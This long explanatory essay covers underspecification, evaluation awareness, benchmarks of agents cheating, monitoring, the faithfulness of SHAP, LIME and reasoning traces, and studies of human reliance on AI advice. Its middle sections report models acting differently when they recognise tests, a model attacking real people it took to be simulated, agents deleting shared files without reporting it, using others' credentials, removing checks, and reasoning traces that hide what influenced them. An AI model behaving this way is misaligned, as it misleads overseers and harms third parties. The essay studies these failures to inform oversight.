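Barez and colleagues pointed out that a sound model and one that uses a shortcut can get the same test score.

A lender has records of 10,000 past applicants from a town divided by a river. The 5,000 north of the river all earn more than £30,000, and the 5,000 south of it all earn less. Repayment depends on income here. 5% of higher earners default, against 30% of lower earners, which is too many for the lender to make money. One model approves people who earn over £30,000, and another approves people with a northern postcode. On the past records, both approve the same 5,000 people, of whom 250 default, so no statistic computed from the decisions can distinguish the two models.

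There are in fact endless models with this score. Write *x* = 1 for a high income and *z* = 1 for a northern postcode, with 0 otherwise. Any model that computes

$$s = w\,x + (1-w)\,z$$

gives the same result for every past applicant, whatever the weight *w*, because *x* and *z* are always equal. The data leave *w* open, and the training procedure settles it for reasons unrelated to who repays. Researchers call this underspecification.

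Then a factory closes in the north and an office opens in the south. Among the next 10,000 applicants, 1,000 northerners have low incomes and 1,000 southerners have high ones.

| | Income model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|
| Past applicants approved | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Defaults among them | 250 | 250 |
| New applicants approved | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Defaults among them | 250 | 500 |
| New high earners refused | 0 | 1,000 |

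The postcode model's defaults double, and it turns away 1,000 good customers. A larger test set from the old town would not have revealed the danger, because the two models would have agreed on every past applicant even if there had been a million. Income and postcode rarely agree this perfectly in real data. But if they had disagreed for 200 of the 10,000 past applicants, the models' overall accuracy could have differed by at most two percentage points, which a lender might have dismissed as noise.

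D'Amour and colleagues documented the problem in real systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In one experiment, they trained several models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs, varying only the random numbers used in training. The models did about equally well on ordinary test images, but their accuracy diverged on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

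Someone who could read *w* would see the problem in this example at once, but so would a tester who took one application, changed only the postcode and ran it again. The lender did not suspect that postcode might matter. It can test a scoring model with ten fields without any such suspicion, by varying each field in turn. A language model that reads whole letters has far too many things to vary, so the tester needs some idea of where to look, which internal evidence could provide.

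### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because tests often contain clues, such as invented data or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke a particular response. A credit-scoring model handles both kinds of case in exactly the same way. When a model recognises or suspects that it is in a test, this is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that models get better at recognising tests as they become more capable, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

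Evaluation awareness is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

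*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six OpenAI models it studied responded worse to warnings and restrictions during long tasks in a safety test than in comparable situations from real use. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the reverse of the obvious worry, that a model will behave well when tested and badly afterwards.

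A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. When models correctly inferred that the test was checking whether they would respect warnings, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When they thought it was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions, a purpose that might make ignoring a warning look like the right answer, they succeeded in only 22.8%. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model that it was in a test, its results did not change significantly, but telling it the right or wrong objective moved them substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched real cases only approximately, and six models from one developer are a small sample.

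In a more alarming incident, during one of AISI's own tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated reruns in which the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation can thus accompany worse conduct in the real world.

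A lender can't correct for this error because its direction is unknown. If models always behaved a little better in tests than in real use, the lender could mark their scores down. But the gap can be ten points or more in either direction, so no number of clean tests can establish an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

Evidence from a model's internals may help here, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review records of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. In 43% of them, readings of the model's internals linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A lender would need that estimate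 to correct a test score.

### What tests do well

A firm choosing between products usually wants to know first whether one model fails much more often than another. Finding that out takes very few test cases, whereas certifying that a model almost never fails takes tens of thousands.

The security company Gray Swan publishes such comparisons. One benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while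 Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, but repeats of one scenario are far from independent. If each scenario counts as a single case, the 62.8% could be off by as much as 19 points either way as an estimate for similar tasks. Even so, the two ends of the list are far apart. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 4.1%, could be off by up to 8 points, so the gap between it and GPT-6.2 Astra may be due to chance. A buyer can safely use the list to rule out the worst agents, but this evidence is too weak to choose between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

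None of this required inspecting the weights, and any competent tester with black-box access could repeat the exercise. Some evidence also suggests that test rankings remain informative even when models can recognize that they are being tested. In OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use, models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, even though their scores didn't match their level of performance there.

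A test result applies only to the version of the product tested, however. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so a firm learns little from a good result for "Gemini" unless it knows which version it is renting and with what settings. A result also covers only one kind of failure. Fakti.bg reports separate tests in which attackers placed instructions in a model's input to change its behaviour. These attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lender whose agent reads documents supplied by applicants should care about the success rate of such attacks at least as much as about cheating.

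Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. That inference is plausible, but the benchmark did not include such settings. Even without that inference, a busy firm has reason for concern, because at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that performs 1,000 similar tasks a day will cheat on about eight of them.

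Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling cases. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to look for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost ones. Such a search can find a fault too rare to appear in 30,000 random cases. But it doesn't produce an error rate, and if it finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how good the searcher is. The lender would have to judge the searchers as it judged the two inspection teams, by testing them on models with known faults.

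### Watching a model in use

Checking a model's decisions after release removes some of the guesswork, because the lender is observing the version it uses on this year's real applications. Monitoring can also stop some harm, since an automated check can block an agent's action or send it to a person for review.

Monitoring takes longer to find rare faults than common ones. Suppose underwriters review a random 1,000 of the lender's 100,000 decisions each year, or about 83 a month. A fault that affects one decision in 50 has an 81% chance of appearing in the first month's sample, provided that the underwriters recognise it. An error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a year's sample. If the underwriters find no errors in a year, the rule of three puts the error rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows for up to 300 wrong decisions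 a year.

With AI agents, the reviewer is often another language model that reads each action and perhaps the agent's reasoning trace. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many of these techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. The techniques may also be getting less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that allow monitors to catch an agent's misconduct and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI says that monitors miss some misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block bad actions also hide what a model would have done without them.

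A scoring model is easier to monitor, but the lender has to monitor the right thing. Many lenders would check whether the mix of applicants has changed, because they can do that without waiting for anyone to default. In the town divided by a river, that check could easily fail. After the factory closes and the office opens, half the applicants still live in the north, half still earn over £30,000, and the postcode model still approves 5,000 people. Only the relationship between income and postcode has changed, and checking each field separately will miss the change. The lender will first notice a problem when defaults rise, perhaps a year later.

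## Whether explanations describe what the model did

The lender in the town divided by a river could have found its problem before launch if an explanation of the model's decisions had pointed to the postcode. Software that produces such explanations is cheap and common, but an explanation helps only if it is faithful to what the model did. If it would look the same for the postcode model and the income model, it gives the lender no reason to rely on either.

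### Dividing a decision among the inputs

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which it was among the explanation methods that British financial firms used most. It adapts a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when it receives an applicant's true values for the inputs in the set *S* and baseline values for the rest. With *p* inputs in all, the share of input *j* is

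$$\varphi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the output when input *j* switches from its baseline value to its actual value. The fraction weights these changes so that every order of switching the inputs counts equally.

Suppose a lender approves a loan only if income is high and debt is low. Write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and take as the baseline an applicant with low income and high debt, whom the lender refuses. If income switches to "high" first, nothing changes, and the later switch to low debt produces the approval. If debt switches first, the later switch in income produces it. Income therefore receives

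$$\varphi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12,$$

and so does debt. The shares add up to 1, the difference between the output and the baseline.

Suppose a more generous lender approves anyone who has a high income *or* low debt. For an applicant with both, whichever input switches first produces the approval and the other adds nothing, so each again receives one half. Her SHAP values are the same for both lenders, but if she took a pay cut, the strict lender would refuse her and the generous one would still approve her. She therefore can't tell from her SHAP values what a pay cut would do.

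Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. They consider someone who uses an input's share to choose between two descriptions of a model's behaviour near a particular applicant, such as "a higher income raises the score" and "a higher income lowers it". Her specificity is the chance that she accepts the first description when it is true, and her sensitivity is the chance that she rejects it when the second is true. Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin scores 50% on both. For SHAP and similar methods, the theorem states that

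$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods with two properties. The shares must add up to the output minus the baseline, and if a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each share must depend only on that input's own effect. The proof works because the shares also depend on how the model treats baseline cases, which may be very unlike the applicant. A flexible model can behave in any way near the applicant and still produce any given share, if it behaves suitably elsewhere.

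This is a worst-case result for flexible models such as neural networks, and it does not apply to linear ones. To test whether SHAP works better on the models that people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and measured how the output changed when they varied one input at a time. SHAP was close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to. On simple tabular data, some methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case being explained did better. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, a lender can find out how a pay rise would change an applicant's score by entering the higher salary.

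SHAP could still have helped the lender in the divided town, depending on how it filled in the missing inputs. One version varies each field separately. Another uses only combinations that occur in the data, where high earners always live in the north. For an approved northern high earner, the two versions give each field these shares of the difference from the average approval rate of 0.5.

| Model and version of SHAP | Income | Postcode |
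|---|---|---|
| Income model, fields varied separately | 0.5 | 0 |
| Postcode model, fields varied separately | 0 | 0.5 |
| Income model, combinations in the data only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Postcode model, combinations in the data only | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The version that uses only realistic applicants produces the same explanation for both models, so it cannot reveal the fault. The other version reveals it by running the models on applicants who do not appear in the records, such as northerners with low incomes, whom the two models treat differently.

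SHAP tests a model's behaviour on invented cases. Fast versions for decision trees do read the trees, but only to get the same numbers sooner. Most of what businesses call explainability also summarises behavioural evidence. A lender with a SHAP report has not inspected its model's internals, though it may have found a fault that its test set missed.

### Approximating the model, or changing its decision

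LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many slightly altered copies of an application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple rule *g*, usually a linear one, to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big[f(z)-g(z)\big]^2,$$

where *f*(*z*) is the model's output for copy *z* and *π*(*z*) gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The fitted rule's coefficients are the explanation. A large positive coefficient on income means that, among similar applications, those with higher incomes tended to score higher.

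The result depends on how similar the copies are to the applicant. Suppose the strict lender counts anything over £30,000 as a high income, and an applicant with low debt earns £45,000. If LIME varies only her income, between £40,000 and £50,000, the lender approves every copy and income gets a coefficient of zero. If it spreads the copies evenly between £20,000 and £70,000, the lender refuses a fifth of them and income gets a positive coefficient. Each explanation is accurate for the range it covers. A loan officer who sees the zero coefficient without the range could conclude that income was irrelevant.

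A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of telling a customer that the bank would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower. They suggest that this kind of explanation may suit ordinary customers better than a technical account. It is also the easiest kind to verify, since one query to the model is enough.

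A counterfactual explanation leaves out a lot. Several changes might each have secured the loan, and calling one the smallest requires some way to compare £1,000 of income with a year in the same job. The explanation also describes how the model treated only one person, so the lender would have to collect counterfactuals for many applicants to learn about the whole model. In the divided town, the lender would find that a northern postcode would have secured a loan for every southerner the postcode model refused. But if it had searched only among things applicants can easily change, such as their debts, it would never have tried a different postcode.

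### When explanations conflict

Because these methods measure different things, they often give different answers about the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one method identified a past bankruptcy as a reason to refuse and another identified it as a reason to approve. In 86% of responses to a separate online study of 24 data scientists, participants either settled such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

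Two explanation methods can conflict even when both calculations are correct. For the applicant earning £45,000, SHAP gives income half the credit and a narrow LIME gives it none. The danger is that a firm chooses the explanation it finds most reassuring. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would spare data scientists some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. This would happen if the lender reconciled the two versions of SHAP by adopting the uninformative one.

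Explanations also change when a firm retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of inputs by importance can always be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are correlated. Suppose two equally accurate models use salary and bonus, which tend to rise together, but one relies more on salary and the other more on bonus. A faithful ranking has to put salary first for one model and bonus first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking cannot leave the two inputs tied. A computer has checked the proof.

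Caraker and colleagues tested how often this happens by training 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random numbers used in training. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated inputs changed order of importance in more than 10% of the models. They also simulated a lender with 10,000 applications and five related measures of income. Across 25 versions of the lender's model, the main reason for refusal varied for 43.2% of refused applicants. But real data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an American lender, produced no unstable pairs, because the correlated inputs differed clearly in importance.

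An unstable explanation can still be faithful. If the lender's current model relies on salary, "salary" is the true reason for a refusal even if an equally good model would have relied on bonus. But the reason may change when the model is retrained. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models and reporting ties. In the simulation, this gave every refused applicant a stable main reason. But the lender uses only one model, and the average mostly describes models that did not make the decision. Averaging is a reasonable way to find out which inputs help predict default, but a poor way to look for a fault in the lender's model.

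Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation methods:

- An explanation may not match how the model actually reached its decision.
- A small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- There is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

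There is evidence that people can manipulate models to produce misleading explanations, which should worry a lender whose vendor supplies both the model and the explanations.

The other problems are harder to catch because there is no accepted measure of an explanation's accuracy. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but it never learns the "true" share of a refusal that was due to income. It can still test whether an explanation predicts what the model will do next, and researchers have applied this test to language models.

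### What a language model writes about its own reasoning

A reasoning trace is itself an output of the model, although it looks much more like a view of the model at work than a list of SHAP values does. A trace may list an applicant's steady income and modest debts as reasons that a loan seems safe, but something it does not mention may have influenced the answer.

Researchers often check for this by asking a model the same question twice, once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should include that influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 test of this kind by Chen and colleagues, which used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now well out of date.

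Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and another said that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size hardly predicted this share. Traces acknowledged hints about the model's own earlier answer 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

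These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost double its earlier result, and Young thinks this was partly due to more explicit hints and different marking. Two ways of marking the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a falsehood, since any account of reasoning leaves something out. But an explanation that left out the influence of an applicant's race would still be inadequate for a lender.

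The source of the influence matters too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models with published weights clues about a user's preferences, such as her political views. They put some clues in the user's message and others in material that the model received through a tool, such as emails or browsing history. They then counted how often an answer followed the preference, and how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor it. The share of all answers tailored without any record is

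$$\text{unrecorded} = \text{followed}\times(1-\text{recorded}).$$

If half of a model's answers follow the preference and the traces record the decision in 40% of those answers, then 30% of all its answers are slanted without any sign of it in the trace.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. This is a problem for businesses because agents get much of their information through tools. Suppose a lender's agent reads a loan officer's emails, learns that she wants to approve an applicant, and slants its recommendation to suit her. Her manager could read the agent's reasoning trace and find only a sensible discussion of the applicant's income.

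There is better news about whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make judgments about people described by a few facts, such as whether an employee would soon leave a company, and to explain their answers. Other models then tried to predict each model's answer for a slightly different person, with and without its explanation. The measure was the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

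$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it provides 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The actual figures ranged from 11% to 37%, and the conclusion held when Mayne and colleagues used reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outside observers lack.

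But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. A loan officer who used a model's explanations to anticipate its decisions would do better on average than one who ignored them, but she would have no way to tell which explanations were misleading.

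There is less evidence about the newest commercial models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out that hint tests detect only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model settles on an answer and then writes a plausible justification. A model may also use the trace as working space for a calculation that the words do not describe, which researchers look for by altering the trace and checking whether the answer suffers. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, which they look for by rewording the trace. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of these tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

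Most customers could not run such tests themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of the traces, not the traces themselves. Customers can't use the final answer as a substitute, because it often leaves out what the trace mentions. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint but only about 28.6% of final answers did. So a firm that rents a model may be reading a summary that omits part of the trace, which may itself be incomplete.

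### Models that are their own explanation

An interpretable model avoids the question of faithfulness, because reading the explanation means reading the model. One example is a generalised additive model, in which the score is a sum of separate effects,

$$s = b + f_1(\text{income}) + f_2(\text{debt}) + f_3(\text{years in job}) + \dots,$$

and the lender can plot each *f* as a curve to see how many points any income or debt is worth. SHAP has no trouble with such a model. Each input's share is simply the height of its curve for this applicant minus the curve's average height. In other words, SHAP is most dependable on models that the lender could have read without it.

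If the lender in the divided town had used a scorecard that gave all its points to postcode, the scorecard would have alarmed anyone who read it. The lender would not have needed to invent applicants or choose between versions of SHAP to see what the score depended on.

Making a model readable may reduce its accuracy somewhat. An additive model makes errors when the effect of one input depends on another. For example, a large loan might be a warning sign for someone with irregular earnings but not for someone on a salary. Developers can fix this by adding a term for that pair of inputs, which the lender can inspect as a grid. Ten inputs make 45 pairs, few enough for a person to check. A neural network can also use combinations of three or more inputs, so any advantage it has over the additive model with pairs would have to come largely from those.

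Experts disagree about how much better complex models predict. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that advanced models can predict better but are often harder to explain. Rudin gives examples in which simple, readable models did about as well as complex ones, but these date from 2018 or earlier, so they do not show how readable models compare with the best current methods. A lender can measure the difference on its own data by fitting both kinds of model to past applicants and comparing them on later ones. Suppose each model would approve 50,000 people a year, and 5% of those approved by the readable model would default, compared with 4.8% for the complex one. The complex model would prevent 100 defaults a year, saving £500,000 if each default costs £5,000. The lender could then decide whether that saving would cover the cost of inspecting the complex model and of any faults the inspection might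 miss.

Even a model of a readable type, such as a decision tree, can be too large to understand as a whole. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once. A tree with 500 branches is still useful because a loan officer can trace any single decision through it, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind and spot what is wrong with it.

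Language has no equivalent of a scorecard. Scorecards work because a field such as income means much the same thing whatever the other fields contain, but what a word implies depends on the words around it. "Never" is reassuring in "I have never missed a payment" and worrying in "I have never had a steady job", so no fixed number of points for "never" can be right. Covering every ordered pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take 2.5 billion terms, far too many to read, and many sentences depend on combinations of more than two words. A simple word count cannot write a reply to a customer, though it may be good enough to sort complaints by topic.

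A lender can still limit how much of a decision depends on a language model. The model could extract an applicant's salary, employer and start date from her documents, and a readable scorecard could then use those fields to make the decision. The extraction would remain opaque, but staff could check its results. If the model mistook a monthly salary for an annual one, the scorecard would reject the applicant for low income, and anyone who compared the extracted salary with her payslip would see the mistake.

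## Experiments with people: whether explanations lead to better decisions

Many lenders leave the final decision to a loan officer, who sees the model's recommendation and has a few minutes to accept or override it. An explanation is useful to her if it helps her accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments. On average, people made better decisions with an AI's advice than without it, but explaining the advice added little.

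### Two kinds of acceptance

A hypothetical lender sends its loan officers 1,000 borderline applications a year, each with a model's recommendation to approve or refuse, and 900 of the recommendations are correct. The lender tests two styles of explanation. A persuasive style makes officers accept more recommendations, both correct and incorrect, while an informative style helps them tell which are correct.

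| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong ones accepted | All accepted | Right decisions if the model is 90% accurate | Right decisions if it is 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 78% | 760 | 680 |
| Persuasive | 90% | 85% | 89.5% | 825 | 675 |
| Informative | 85% | 30% | 79.5% | 835 | 805 |

A lender that tracked only how often its loan officers agreed with the model would conclude that the persuasive explanations worked and the informative ones did almost nothing. Counting correct decisions is better but still not enough, because the two styles lead to nearly the same number of correct decisions while the model is 90% accurate. The results differ when the model gets worse, which is when the lender most needs its officers to notice the model's mistakes.

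If the model is right a fraction *q* of the time, and officers accept a fraction *a* of its right recommendations and *b* of its wrong ones, the share of right decisions is

$$qa+(1-q)(1-b).$$

An explanation that raises *a* by Δ*a* and *b* by Δ*b* therefore improves decisions only if

$$q\,\Delta a>(1-q)\,\Delta b.$$

The persuasive style raises *a* by 10 points and *b* by 25, so it helps if the model is right more than 71% of the time and does harm otherwise. Persuading people to agree with a good model can improve their decisions without making them any better at spotting its mistakes. Separate figures for *a* and *b* are needed to show whether people became better at spotting mistakes or only agreed more often.

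Even then, an officer who accepts a correct recommendation may have reached the same conclusion by herself. Raees and Papangelis describe newer experiments that ask people for a decision before showing them the AI's advice, and then look only at the cases where the two disagree. If an officer starts out wrong in 40 cases where the model is right and changes her mind in 30 of them, she has taken good advice 75% of the time. If she starts out right in 20 cases where the model is wrong and keeps her decision in eight, she has resisted bad advice 40% of the time. Of the 22 studies in their review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, but only about ten reported these more detailed measures.

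### The average effect of an explanation

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) In each, people had to choose between predefined answers, and the outcome was the share they got right. To compare experiments with different tasks, Haag divided each difference between groups by the spread of individual scores:

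$$d=\frac{\text{average with explanations}-\text{average in the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}.$$

People given AI advice with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people given no advice, across 4,589 participants. They scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people given the same kind of advice without an explanation, across 7,706 participants (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the advice. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the differences would be about 8 points and a little over 1 point.

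Even 0.09 may overstate the added benefit of explanations. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, checking, for example, whether the researchers assigned people to groups properly and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The added benefit was 0.28 in the experiments with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the 0.05 is too small to distinguish from zero. Leaving out the high-risk experiments reduced the overall figure to 0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero.

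The type of explanation made no clear difference. Methods that estimate how much each input contributed to the output, such as SHAP, scored 0.11, showing people similar cases scored 0.07, and counterfactual explanations scored −0.02. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. Counterfactuals may suit customers, but there is no sign here that they help the person making the decision.

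An average this close to zero could include explanations that help a lot and others that do harm. Haag found more variation between results than chance would produce, but most of it came from five of the 68 comparisons. A more serious limitation is that the share of right answers combines *a* and *b*, so a small average doesn't mean that people ignored the explanations. If the AI is wrong half the time, an explanation that made people accept 10 points more of its right answers and 10 points more of its wrong ones would leave the share of right answers unchanged.

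Participants may also have had too little practice to learn how the explanations could help them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had collected for a 2024 review. The typical participant attended one session, had no practice cases, judged about 30 real ones and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave people the right answers as they went along.

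Berger and colleagues used a stricter standard than Haag, comparing the person and the AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. When people got explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse by 0.31, and this result was clear. When people got both, the pair did better by 0.30, but the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no benefit. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

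It is plausible that feedback helps, but the evidence is thin. After enough cases with known outcomes, an officer might notice that the model tends to be wrong when its explanation attributes its output mostly to job tenure, which she could not learn from the explanations alone. However, none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Only five had both feedback and explanations, and one of those, by Bansal and colleagues, supplied 36 of the 65 results.

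Lenders can't easily give their officers feedback on new applications, because the outcomes come so late, but they can train them on old loans. An officer could work through 200 applications from three years ago, see the model's recommendation and explanation for each, make her decision and immediately learn whether the borrower repaid. She would learn nothing about applicants the lender refused, but she would get far more practice than most participants in these experiments had.

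### Explanations written by language models

A language model can add a fluent justification to any answer, including a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such justifications affect readers. They gave 308 American adults hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta that was wrong half the time. Some answers came alone, and others with a one-paragraph explanation, links to three sources, or both. They generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why an answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

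| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Right final answers (AI right half the time) | Right final answers if the AI were 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

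The last two columns follow from the formula above. The final column assumes that people would still accept the same shares of right and wrong answers if Theta were more accurate.

Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so participants who saw only the answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both and made participants less inclined to look further. Without an explanation or sources, participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question after 65.3% of wrong answers. With an explanation, this fell to 27.6%.

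Sources made participants agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, which is what a firm would want from any kind of explanation, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click, though the people who clicked may have been more careful. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and language models sometimes supply links that are none of these.

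Whether sources work better alone or with an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Sources alone gave the best results when Theta was right half the time. If acceptance rates stayed the same, adding the explanation would give better results once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, because the explanation would then mostly persuade people to accept right answers.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, making Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, even though the figures they needed were on the screen, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Some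 of this gap may be due to the questions, since the contradictions arose by accident on three particular topics.

These explanations gave arguments for an answer, but nothing in the procedure ensured that they described how a model had reached it. Readers easily confuse the two. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them thought its responses described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers.

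### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

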